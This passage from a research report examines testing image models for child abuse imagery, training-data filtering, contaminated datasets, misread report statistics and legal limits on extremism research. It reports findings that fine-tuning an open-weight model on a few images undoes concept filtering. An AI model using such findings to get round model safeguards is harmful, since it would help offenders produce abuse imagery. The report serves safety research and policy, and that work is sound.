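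Developers can work through a partner, but this is slow. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools for detecting child sexual abuse, relies on authorised organisations to store and review the material. When one of its detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those organisations to tell them what went wrong. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Tech Policy Press that the group would do more red teaming if it could, but held back because of "so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". Some of the work that Thorn avoids is probably legal, which makes this a chilling effect.

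### What developers do instead

Some developers run proxy tests. Others do not test for abuse imagery at all, according to a 2025 study by Grossman and colleagues at Stanford that Kale and colleagues cite. It is not known how many companies do each, partly because few discuss the matter in public. They may fear that describing a test in detail would amount to admitting a crime. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and Civitai, a site where people share image models, promised in 2024 to follow safety principles from Thorn that include red teaming for abuse imagery. Anthropic told Tech Policy Press that its own experts red team for child sexual exploitation material, but its public account of this work did not explain how.

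Kale and colleagues also read the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. OpenAI's document for its video generator Sora 2 reported an evaluation for abuse imagery. The documents for Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1, and for the image models FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion XL, reported none. Midjourney, Grok Imagine and Runway's Gen 4.5 had no such document. The survey measures only what the companies disclose, and they may have safeguards that they don't describe, but regulators and parents have only these disclosures to rely on.

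Thorn suggests assuming that a model can produce sexual pictures of children if it can produce both pictures of children and pictures of naked adults. Developers can lawfully test for both abilities. The rule is cautious and would probably flag a large share of general-purpose image models that allow nudity. Whether it is too cautious depends on how readily models combine things they learned separately.

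### Can clean training data make a test unnecessary?

If developers could show that a model with clean training data cannot produce abuse imagery, they would have much less need to test it. But deleting every illegal picture from billions of images is hard, because detection software makes mistakes and people cannot safely review so much material. Kale and colleagues therefore ask whether removing, say, 99.9% of the illegal pictures would be enough. Nobody has been able to answer this directly, because the researcher would need a dataset containing abuse imagery and would have to try to generate more.

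Their experiment with blond hair and glasses addresses part of the problem. The pictures came from a public collection of celebrity faces. Each model learned from about 4,000 pictures of people with one hair colour and no glasses, plus 64 to 4,000 pictures of people with glasses but not that hair colour.

When the training data included 750 pictures of glasses, about 0.1% of the generated images showed a blond person wearing them. With 1,000 pictures, 1.5% did, so the ability appeared quite suddenly. The team then tried to steer a model towards combining glasses with black hair. The two features appeared together in 9% of images when the training data included only 64 pictures of glasses, and in 27% when it included 250.

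The change of hair colour makes the two sets of figures hard to compare exactly, but the gap is large. A developer who tried only some ordinary requests might see a rate close to zero, even though a determined user could get the combination about a quarter of the time. Kale and colleagues call the first rate the model's propensity and the second its capability. They think the sudden threshold gives some hope that partial cleaning could work, though the cleaning would have to be thorough if 64 pictures are enough for the combination to appear in one image in ten.

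In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger measure, removing one of the two ingredients of abuse imagery from the training data. Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children rather than sexual content because "under 18" is easier to define than "sexually explicit". They used a child wearing glasses as a stand-in for abuse imagery.

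Researchers first tested whether software can find all the children in a dataset, using more than 20 methods that examined the pictures, the captions or both. The best method found 94% of the pictures with children in one test set, but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures that showed only adults. The best method on another test set found 92%. Checking a dataset of two billion images one at a time with these methods would take between 10 and 476 years. Developers can shorten this by using many computers at once, but that costs money.

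The team then trained image models from scratch on two datasets, with and without the filter, and asked people to judge the results. They calculated how many attempts someone would need for a 95% chance of getting at least one picture of a child in glasses.

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Share of pictures of children that the filter found | 94% | 87% |
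| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed after filtering, with handwritten requests | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed after filtering, with automated requests | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age of the child, before and after filtering (handwritten requests) | 7.6 and 15.0 | 7.4 and 15.4 |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A result of 12 attempts means that 22% to 24% of individual attempts succeeded, and a result of 7 means 35% to 39%. Although the filter had removed the great majority of the children, the models still produced the forbidden combination in at least a fifth of attempts.

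Filtering made success less frequent and made the children look about seven years older. The age difference could matter to offenders and to the courts, since some states punish images of younger children more severely. But when the team fine-tuned the filtered models on a small set of ordinary pictures of children, most of the effect on success disappeared. The model from the smaller dataset then took one more attempt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the model from the larger dataset took no more. Fine-tuning also reversed the increase in apparent age, but only partly. When the team adapted models to depict one particular child, filtering made no significant difference.

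Better detection might strengthen the filter, so Creţu and colleagues also tested a case of perfect filtering, using the Pokémon character Sprigatito. It appeared in November 2022, after the version of Stable Diffusion they used had been trained, so the model could not have seen it. They asked for the character by name and tried 20 descriptions of it, five times each, but never got a recognisable picture. Then they fine-tuned the model on 200 images, and 87 of the next 100 pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for a kitten, which might have helped, so they repeated the work with the letters scrambled and got 85 such pictures.

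Perfect filtering thus stopped people who could only type requests, but not those who could retrain the model. Very thorough filtering might protect a company that keeps its model on its own servers and prevents users from fine-tuning it, but it would give the developer of an open-weight model almost no protection.

The two teams' results are reasonably consistent. Kale and colleagues' model began to combine features noticeably at about 1,000 pictures of glasses, and the smaller dataset in the second study still held almost 10,000 pictures of children after filtering. But it would be unwise to treat 1,000 as a safe limit, because the studies used different models and datasets, and researchers do not yet know whether the threshold depends on the number of pictures or on their share of the dataset.

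Developers could also remove all pictures of people from the training data. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier project in which researchers did this and then could not get the model to produce any image of a person. The method seems to work against ordinary requests, but few customers would want a model that cannot depict people.

### How much glasses can reveal

The proxy may exaggerate the danger in one respect. Glasses are small and affect only part of the face, but sexual imagery involves bodies and poses, which might be harder for a model to combine with what it has learned about children. Most of the pictures that Creţu and colleagues generated showed faces, and any bodies that appeared were clothed.

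In other respects, the study may understate the risk. Its models were small and learned from millions of images, whereas commercial models learn from billions. Larger models tend to be better at combining concepts, and a filter that misses 6% of images of children leaves far more of them in a larger dataset. In the study, the model trained on the larger dataset needed fewer attempts, although its filter also missed a larger share of the images of children.

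It is also unclear what should count as success. The people who judged the images sometimes disagreed about whether an image showed a child in glasses. For abuse imagery, the relevant judgement would be an offender's, and researchers know little about which features would make a generated image useful to an offender. Creţu and colleagues suggest that future research analyse offenders' collections, which again requires access to illegal material.

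Researchers usually deal with such doubts by checking the proxy against the real thing. For example, someone who tests a drug on mice can later test it in people. Creţu and colleagues cannot check their proxy this way because the experiment would be illegal where they work. They acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the proxy and the real thing.

Proxy tests can still refute a general assurance. If a developer claimed that its model could not make abuse imagery because its training data contained none, it would be enough to point to the model that generated blond people in glasses without having been trained on any. Proxy tests are much weaker as proof of safety. A model that failed to combine children with glasses might still be able to make abuse imagery, and no proxy result gives a rate that a regulator could apply to real abuse imagery.

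Some evidence comes from actual use. In Moderated Content's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a podcast from Stanford, the host Alex Stamos described people who retrain Stable Diffusion on adult pornography and then warn users that the result may produce abuse imagery by accident. His guest David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, agreed. This looks like a model combining two lawful subjects without anyone intending it, but the cause could also be real abuse imagery, which Thiel had found in a dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion.

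### Abuse imagery in LAION-5B

The dataset was LAION-5B, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. It held about 5.85 billion entries, each with a caption and a link to a picture on the web. Developers downloaded the pictures from those links to train their models. In December 2023, Thiel's report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* showed that some of the links led to child sexual abuse imagery.

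Thiel could not lawfully collect the suspicious pictures and look through them, so he used hash matching to compare the linked pictures with lists of known abuse images. For pictures on no list, he used software to pick out likely candidates. Outside organisations with the authority to view these pictures, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, then checked them. The Stanford team did not view the images. The report identified 3,226 suspected entries, of which these organisations had confirmed 1,008.

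That is roughly one suspected entry in every 1.8 million, and it is probably an undercount. Hash matching misses uncatalogued images, and many of the links had stopped working by the time Thiel tried them.

The material had understandably gone unnoticed. LAION assembled the dataset automatically, and computers rather than people downloaded and processed the pictures. LAION had also tried to remove illegal content before release. Creţu and colleagues cite this as one of the most prominent examples of such filtering, so users had some reason to think the problem was under control. An outsider who suspected otherwise could not open the files to check, because any abuse imagery found that way would then be in their possession. The discovery required someone who had access to matching tools and a partner with legal authority, and who chose to look although no law required it.

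LAION withdrew the dataset in the same month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 links using lists from organisations including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. Retraining a model from scratch is the surest remedy, but Kale and colleagues note that this can be prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods for erasing a concept from a finished model offer no firm guarantee, and users can often get around them. In any case, people had long since downloaded copies of Stable Diffusion that its developers could not recall. Creţu and colleagues chose the same early design for their experiments partly because it is popular with offenders.

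It is unclear how much the abuse imagery contributed to what these models can do. Thiel thought it probably had some effect, but he could not separate that effect from the models' ability to combine the concepts of children and adult sexual content. To measure the effect, someone would have to train one model with the illegal images and another without them, then ask both for abuse imagery.

The discovery also affects the legal position of anyone who tests these older models. If Pfefferkorn is right that an image "involves" a real child when the model learned from photographs of real abuse, the Constitution would probably not protect a sexual image of a child generated by an early version of Stable Diffusion, even if the child did not exist. Prosecutors in the Anderegg case did not make this argument, and the appeals court did not rule on it. Until a court rules on it, testers have the least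 legal protection when they test some of the models that offenders are known to use.

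## What do the figures on AI abuse imagery measure?

The most quoted figure is 1.5 million reports in 2025. Nearly three quarters came from one company that was checking its training data, and almost all of that company's reports turned out to be false alarms. The counts include only what people searched for, found and chose to report, so they are a poor guide to how much AI abuse imagery exists and an even worse guide to whether it leads to more abuse of children.

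### The American reports

US companies report suspected child exploitation to NCMEC, the national hotline, through its CyberTipline. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Part of the first increase may come from an October 2023 change to the reporting form that let companies mark files as AI-generated. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gives 440,419 reports for the first half of 2025, up from 6,835 in the same period of 2024, but does not explain what they contained.

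The New York Times had already published a somewhat higher count for the same six months, 485,000 reports, under a headline about AI-generated images "flooding the internet". According to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Amazon had filed 380,000 of them, and she spent months wondering why. In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, also published in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), revealed that Amazon had been checking material from the web against hashes of known abuse imagery before training its models on it. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports in that half-year therefore had nothing to do with AI-generated images.

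The confusion started with a single checkbox on the form, marked "Generative AI", which officially meant that a file seemed to contain AI-generated content. But companies also ticked it when a user typed a request for abuse imagery, when someone uploaded an old abuse photograph to an AI tool, and when they found such photographs in training data. NCMEC had told Pfefferkorn's team about these different uses in February 2025, before any of the half-year figures came out.

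Most of Amazon's reports did not involve abuse imagery. Hash matching can allow for small differences between two files, and the company doing the scan decides how close a match must be. Amazon chose a loose setting to avoid missing anything. After its staff reviewed the matches, Amazon (2026) told Senator Charles Grassley that 1,093,671 of its 1,098,047 reports, or 99.6%, were false positives. It retracted those reports, leaving 4,376.

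The scanner wrongly flagged only a small share of the items it checked. Amazon reported scanning "billions" of items in its transparency report. If the total was two billion, about one item in 1,800 was wrongly flagged. Real abuse imagery was so rare in the data that this error rate still produced 250 false alarms for every genuine file.

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) finally broke down the 2025 total at the end of March.

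| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse imagery that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text request | over 30,000 |
| Users altering or engaging with an abuse file through AI, with no text request included | over 145,000 |
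| Other exploitation involving AI, such as grooming by chat | over 3,000 |
| AI involved in some unknown way | over 133,000 |

"AI-generated" clearly describes only the 7,000, less than half of one per cent of the total. It probably fits many of the others, since altering an abuse image with AI usually creates a new one. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI abuse imagery, the sum of the third, fourth and fifth rows. That count is defensible, but four fifths of it comes from the fifth row, where it is hard to tell what the users did. The rows add up to only about 1.43 million, and NCMEC does not account for the rest of the total.

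Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is still about 400,000, six times the total for 2024. The increase outside Amazon may have been larger, because the 2024 total may include some of Amazon's reports. Its AI division filed 30,759 that year, and nobody has said how many carried the AI label. When Bloomberg's story appeared, Pfefferkorn concluded that reports of AI-generated imagery were "very low-volume", relying on an NCMEC official who had said that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". The later breakdown makes the official's statement hard to accept, though the official may have been thinking only of training data.

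NCMEC's staff, who look at the files, provide a better American figure for the imagery itself. Between January 2023 and December 2025 they labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that sent in the files had labelled only about 11,000. So the totals greatly exaggerated the amount of AI imagery that companies were reporting, and the companies failed to label most of it. The 158,000 may include many copies, since only 48% of all the images and 28% of all the videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

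### How the error spread

The day after its article appeared, the New York Times added a correction, which Techdirt quotes. The Times clarified that the 485,000 reports covered attempts to make AI imagery as well as finished images, but did not mention training data. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". The bill was meant to keep abuse imagery out of AI models, and Amazon had filed the reports while trying to do the same.

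Researchers made similar mistakes. Kale and colleagues describe the 440,000 reports as being of AI-generated material, and compare them with 7,000 "in 2023-2024". The 7,000 looks like the count for the first half of 2024 alone, because the total for the two full years was almost 72,000. In July 2026, more than three months after NCMEC published its breakdown, a WebWire press release about research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, still gave 1.5 million as the number of reports of AI-generated abuse imagery. In June, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) had written to NCMEC to ask what a "generative AI nexus" was.

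A badly designed form and Amazon's poor communication seem to explain most of this misunderstanding. A sentence of explanation from Amazon in early 2025 would have prevented it. Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could not have checked the files itself, and it told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week before Bloomberg's story. The taboo also made the error harder for outsiders to catch, because the law kept journalists and academics from opening a sample of the files.

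The misreading also penalised a company for checking its training data. For six months, that company looked like the main source of AI abuse imagery, while companies that checked nothing appeared to have none.

### Why more searching looks like more abuse

Leaving false alarms aside, a simple formula describes any such count:

reports = items in existence × share searched × share reported

The share searched is the proportion of all items that someone scans or looks at. The share reported is the proportion of those that they recognise and report. Usually only the result is public. The invented figures below show why that is a problem.

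| | Items in existence | Share searched | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 1% | 50% | 5,000 |
| Second year, if there is ten times as much imagery | 10,000,000 | 1% | 50% | 50,000 |
| Second year, if companies search ten times as much | 1,000,000 | 10% | 50% | 50,000 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell the two versions of the second year apart. Either might lead to a headline about a tenfold rise in abuse imagery.

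Report counts can rise this much when reporting rules change. In 2024 Congress required online platforms to report child sex trafficking, and their reports rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Trafficking is very unlikely to have increased twelvefold in two years. NCMEC says that it is now getting "a more realistic reflection" of the problem, but it has been less careful with its AI figures.

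Recent data from xAI are harder to interpret. Fernández (2026), who handles the company's government affairs in the Americas, told Grassley that xAI filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 in 2026 by 22 April. The daily rate in 2026 was about three times the 2025 rate. More people may have been misusing xAI's chatbot, Grok, but the company had also rebuilt its reporting tools and, by 10 January, resubmitted reports on 28,255 users. Fernández did not say whether either total includes the resubmitted reports.

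State figures have the same weakness. Georgia's state police received 14 reports about AI-generated abuse imagery in 2023, 105 in 2024, 202 in 2025 and 448 in the first three months of 2026, according to *Sen. Ossoff Investigating the Risks to Children from AI* (2026), from the senator's office. This category is narrower than NCMEC's, so training data probably does not explain the jump. However, NCMEC can send a report to a state only if the report includes a location, and xAI began supplying much better location data at about that time. Some of the new reports may therefore concern conduct that NCMEC could not previously have linked to Georgia.

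The national total for 2026 could easily mislead people in the other direction. Amazon now has people check each match before it files a report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. This could cut AI-related reports by about a million even if offenders make more imagery.

To measure a trend, somebody has to keep the search constant, for example by searching the same sites in the same way every month. Companies could also publish how many items they scanned, so that others can calculate a rate. Amazon has come close, but it gave the number only as "billions", which is too vague to be much use. No such method would find images that people make with an open-weight model and keep on their own computers, because almost none of those computers are searched before the police seize them.

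### The British counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes smaller numbers that are easier to trust, because its analysts look at the material and confirm that it is illegal. But its announcements use different units and periods, and the figures can show opposite trends. When the UK government announced its scheme for authorised testing, it said that IWF reports of AI abuse imagery had more than doubled, from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. According to the notes at the end of that press release, the number of images and videos fell over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560.

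Both statements are true. The IWF counts a webpage as one report if it has at least one illegal image or video, so analysts had found more pages with fewer items on each, about 13 on average instead of 32. By the end of the year, the fall in the number of items had reversed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 images and videos for 2025, a rise of 14%. If the IWF used the same criteria throughout, it found almost a third of the year's items in November and December. A few large discoveries may be enough to cause such a reversal.

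The criteria may have changed, though. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) cites the IWF's annual report for 193 reports in all of 2024, but the IWF had earlier given 199 for ten months of that year. The annual figure covers "realistic" imagery, and the earlier one may have included other kinds.

Some of the most dramatic percentages come from very small starting numbers. The 400% increase that Kale and colleagues mention appears to be a rise from 42 webpages in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025, figures that The Japan Times reported. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported a 26,362% rise in AI videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. The change was almost certainly real, since video generators improved a great deal in that time, but the percentage is so large mainly because analysts had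 found so few videos before.

In October 2026 the IWF warned that it had found more AI abuse images in six months than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the numbers as 6,310 and 4,512. Both exclude videos, and 2025 was a low year for still images. In the first ten months of 2024 the IWF had counted 6,459 items, of which at most 13 were videos. The new monthly rate is 2.8 times the rate for 2025 but only about 1.6 times the rate for 2024, which is still a substantial rise if the criteria stayed the same.

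Another widely cited IWF figure, 3,512 AI images, comes from one month on a single dark-web forum. That is more than half the number of items the IWF counted everywhere in those ten months of 2024, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on where analysts look. Nobody can scale the figure up to an estimate for the whole internet without knowing how typical the forum was.

AI images are also getting harder to recognize. Analysts used to identify them by their overly polished look, but IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this stopped working in 2025. An analyst who mistakes an AI image for a photograph will still have it removed, but will count it as a photograph. As image models improve, the IWF's count of AI imagery may fall further below the true number.

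### Does synthetic imagery lead to more abuse?

Even a perfect count of AI images would not show whether they cause anyone to abuse a child. The substitution hypothesis is that some people use synthetic images instead of looking for photographs of real abuse or abusing a child themselves. The US Supreme Court made a version of this argument in 2002, suggesting that few producers would risk prosecution for abusing real children if computer-made images would do. The escalation hypothesis is that synthetic images strengthen a sexual interest in children, make it seem normal, or attract people who would never have looked for photographs of real abuse, and that some of these people go on to abuse children.

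Synthetic imagery could stop some people from abusing children and lead others to do so. Suppose 100,000 people start using it, and it stops 500 of them from abusing a child but leads 700 others to do so. There would be 200 more abusers, yet a researcher could interview hundreds of people who sincerely said the images had kept them from offending.

Most of the evidence concerns men the police caught with photographs and videos of real abuse. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined the results of many such studies. About 12% of the men had an official record of a contact offence, meaning a sexual offence against someone in person. In the six studies that also used the men's own accounts, 55% admitted one. Over follow-up periods of one and a half to six years, researchers identified new contact offences by about 2% of the men.

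Both sides can cite these results. The 55% suggests that imagery wasn't an adequate substitute for many of the men, but it doesn't show that viewing led to the abuse, because someone who wants to abuse children may well seek out pictures too. The 2% counts against the idea that viewers usually progress to contact offences. But these men had just been through the courts, some were presumably under supervision, and the gap between 12% and 55% shows how much abuse official records miss. Unlike these men, a person with an image generator can get whatever images they ask for, which might make substitution more satisfying or escalation faster.

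The best-known evidence for substitution is a 2011 study by Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic*. They found that recorded child sexual abuse fell after 1989, when pornography, including abuse imagery, became easy to get. They suggested that artificially produced material might serve the same purpose without harming children. But the communist government also fell in 1989, and policing, the economy and people's willingness to go to the police all changed with it. The number of recorded crimes, like the number of CyberTipline reports, depends on how much gets reported.

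In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material – What's the Harm?*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) warn against treating AI abuse imagery as a way to reduce harm. They argue that the imagery may make it easier to start offending, accustom users to increasingly extreme content, and weaken whatever has kept people with a sexual interest in children from acting on it. The paper reviews these mechanisms, which are plausible, but does not measure how often they operate. Its warning still seems right, because nobody has shown that synthetic imagery prevents abuse, and wrongly assuming that it does would harm children.

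An experiment to test whether synthetic imagery affects child abuse would recruit people with a sexual interest in children, give the imagery to a random half of them, and count how many in each half abused a child. Supplying the images would be a crime in many countries, and no ethics committee would approve a study that might lead to child abuse. If 2% of the people without the images offended and 3% of those with them did, researchers would need about 3,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to rely on participants to admit serious crimes, which researchers in some places would have to report.

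Comparisons between countries or years are lawful but provide weak evidence. People in many countries got access to good image generators at about the same time, so few places can serve as a control group, and police figures change with police effort. A study would probably be more useful if it followed patients in confidential treatment projects, like the German one that Amelung and colleagues describe, and recorded whether they used synthetic images before or after real ones and what they did later. It could not prove cause and effect, because the patients would have chosen for themselves whether to use the images, but it would include many people whom the police have never caught.

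### Harm to identifiable children

Much of the harm from AI abuse imagery occurs regardless of what viewers do next. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children depicted in such imagery, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. Other offenders take a child's face from social media or a school photograph, make a sexual image and use it for blackmail. Some alter old pictures of known victims to show new abuse. The imagery also adds to the material police must work through when they look for children who are being abused now.

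Surveys give some idea of the scale, and their results do not rise when companies search harder. Kale and colleagues report that one in 17 American teenagers surveyed by Thorn said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. They also cite an Australian survey in which 41% of young victims of sexual blackmail said the material used against them had been digitally manipulated.

British children can use a service called Report Remove to ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, and the rise may partly reflect more children knowing about the service.

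A legislator can therefore justify a ban on sexual images of real children without settling the dispute over substitution. The dispute matters most for images of children who do not exist, like those in the Anderegg case.

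## What is known about extremists' use of AI?

Extremists use AI to make propaganda, and a few dozen public cases suggest that some also use it to prepare attacks. Nobody has measured whether AI increases recruitment or attacks. Researchers can study this subject more freely than abuse imagery, since they can often lawfully read extremist material and test whether a model will produce it. But police can arrest them for what they read, courts can make them hand over confidential interviews, and much of the material disappears before anyone studies it.

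### The risk of reading a terrorist manual

Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist. Prosecutors do not have to prove a terrorist motive. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three children at a dance class in Southport in 2024, was also convicted under section 58 of possessing an al-Qaeda training manual, although the authorities did not class his attack as terrorism. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (2026), Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, counts eight people in England and Wales whose main charge in 2024 concerned terrorist manuals.

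A defendant can avoid conviction by showing a reasonable excuse, but the original Act did not say whether research was one. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online without downloading it. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, said this could include watching over someone's shoulder. After debate, the government also agreed to name academic research and journalism as reasonable excuses. EDRi thought this was far from enough, because someone who watches a terrorist video to understand its appeal still risks a long prison sentence. The Act allows excuses it doesn't name, so that person could argue that curiosity was reasonable, but would have to persuade a court.

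Researchers have less protection when they share material. The Terrorism Act 2006 prohibits spreading terrorist publications, and Universities UK's *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities* warns that academic research is not a defence. A scholar who emails a manual to a colleague would probably lack the intent or recklessness that the offence requires, but might have to show this after being arrested.

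### The arrest of Rizwaan Sabir

In 2008 Rizwaan Sabir was studying Islamic extremism for a master's degree at the University of Nottingham. He downloaded the al-Qaeda training manual for his dissertation and a PhD application. His copy came from the US Department of Justice's website, according to the civil-liberties group Statewatch. Sabir sent it to Hicham Yezza, a friend on the university's staff, to print.

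In May, police arrested both men under the Terrorism Act. Sabir expected to be out within a couple of hours (Newman, 2008, *Nottingham scholar held for 6 days under anti-terror law*), but police held them for six days and then released them without charge.

The university's vice-chancellor told staff that they had no "right" to study terrorist materials, though there was no "prohibition" either. He wrote that researchers would probably have a defence but "may be held in custody for some time while the matter is investigated" (Times Higher Education, *Researchers have no 'right' to study terrorist materials*). Jane Fae later accused the university, in Index on Censorship, of a witch hunt against academics who questioned its commitment to free speech. In 2011 Nottinghamshire Police settled Sabir's claim for £20,000. Sabir said that a "cloud of suspicion" had hung over him for three years (Soni,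 2011, *Student compensated after terror arrest*).

The 2019 amendment might not have spared Sabir his first days in custody, because the police would still have had to find out whether he was really doing research. Universities have tried to make this quick to check. Under the Universities UK guidance, first published in 2012, researchers declare sensitive material when they apply for ethics approval and keep it in a password-protected folder on a university server. An ethics officer sees only the researchers' names and the titles of the documents. Police who find a suspicious file can ask that officer whether its owner is a registered researcher.

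University rules for storing extremist material probably prevent some arrests, but they also make research harder to check. In the Universities UK model, only the researcher who stored a document can open it. Durham University's *Policy on research involving terrorist or violent extremist materials* forbids passing stored files to anyone outside the project. To check a finding, a researcher elsewhere would have to collect the material again, if it was still online.

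The scheme may also increase suspicion of people who stay outside it. Universities UK says that once such stores are common, undeclared material will look worse than it does now. The organisation offers no store to undergraduates who read extremist sites for an essay or out of curiosity. It suggests advising them to stop, and withdrawing email privileges from those who ignore the advice. These students would find it hard to work out the rules themselves. University of Cambridge's *Security-sensitive research material* states that "security-sensitive research material" has no legal definition and that whether it is lawful to have a document can depend as much on the circumstances as on its contents.

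### The Boston College interviews

Researchers can read what an extremist group publishes, but they usually have to talk to members to learn why they joined or what they asked a chatbot. Few people will discuss their crimes unless they believe the conversation is private.

In 2001 researchers sponsored by Boston College began recording interviews with former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other paramilitary groups for the Belfast Project, an oral history of the conflict in Northern Ireland. They promised to keep each recording confidential until the interviewee died, and used a code to hide the interviewees' names.

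In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed the college on behalf of the British government, which was investigating the murder of Jean McConville. The IRA had abducted and killed McConville in 1972. She was a mother of ten whom it suspected of being an informer. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, lawyers for the academics argued that disclosure would frighten off sources and hamper future research on controversial subjects. A federal appeals court rejected the academics' case in 2012, holding that they could not claim the privilege journalists sometimes use to protect their sources. The following year the court limited the order to 11 interviews related to the murder, and the police in Northern Ireland obtained them.

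The college called the second ruling a victory. Susan Michalczyk, who led its branch of a professors' association, said that "11 interviews is better than 85" but that the principle was still at stake, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Win for History Scholars*. The court still had a strong reason for its decision, because a murder had gone unpunished for forty years and it would be odd if a historian's promise could protect the people responsible.

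The project had offered confidentiality only "to the extent that American law allows", according to Courthouse News' *Britain Inches Closer Toward Confidential IRA Interviews*. Researchers learned from the case that the law can allow very little. They can warn people about the risk, in which case people tell them less, or they can avoid asking about particular crimes. Neither approach is much help in finding out whether a chatbot helped to plan an attack.

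### Is the field short of first-hand evidence?

Critics have long complained that terrorism researchers mostly recycle newspaper reports and each other's work. More than 80% of the articles in the field's two leading journals in the late 1990s relied entirely on secondary sources, according to an earlier review cited in *Research on Terrorism, 2007–2016* (Schuurman, 2018).

Schuurman examined 2,552 articles from nine journals and found that 53.8% used at least some primary data, such as interviews or terrorists' own writings. The share rose from 48.1% in 2007 to 59.5% in 2016. Sabir's arrest and the Boston College subpoena both happened during those years and did not stop the field from improving, though it might have improved faster without them.

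The improvement is probably real, but a ten-minute telephone call counts the same as years of fieldwork. Interviews with police officers also count the same as interviews with militants, so the figures do not show whether researchers got closer to extremists. Only 7.8% of the articles used terrorists' own speeches and writings as their main evidence, while 39.2% relied solely on reviews of existing literature.

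*From Gates to Grids*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes later assessments as also cautiously optimistic. But one of them, by Morrison in 2022, cites Schuurman's count in support, so it is not entirely independent of it. Schuurman's data end in 2016, several years before anyone could study chatbots like today's.

### Removal and archives

In 2025 Europol (the European Union's police agency) and national authorities sent 61,412 referrals about terrorist content to 99 hosting companies, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). A referral asks a company to check the material against its own rules and consider removing it. Companies also remove a great deal without being asked. Removal keeps propaganda away from potential recruits, but it also destroys an unknown amount of evidence when nobody has saved a copy.

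The extremist material that remains online is a selected sample, and it could mislead anyone trying to measure extremists' use of AI. Hash matching misses newly generated files, so AI-made propaganda may stay online more often than older material, in which case a researcher who searched a platform a year later would overestimate its share. The researcher could also underestimate that share if extremists post their AI-made material mainly in private channels.

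A few archives preserve part of the record. Jihadology, founded by the researcher Aaron Zelin, collects statements and videos from jihadist groups. To see the most sensitive items, visitors must register and give a professional affiliation. In Britain, an academic who uses the archive can rely on the research excuse in section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, but a curious member of the public may not have a legal excuse.

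Technology companies share a database of hashes through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Nobody can turn a hash back into the video it came from, so historians would gain little from access. Universities store the actual files, but separately for each researcher. Data enclaves, which let researchers analyse material without copying it, might open these collections to more people.

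### What extremists have done with AI

GIFCT (2025) separates extremists' documented misuse of AI from experts' concerns about the future. The two are easy to confuse.

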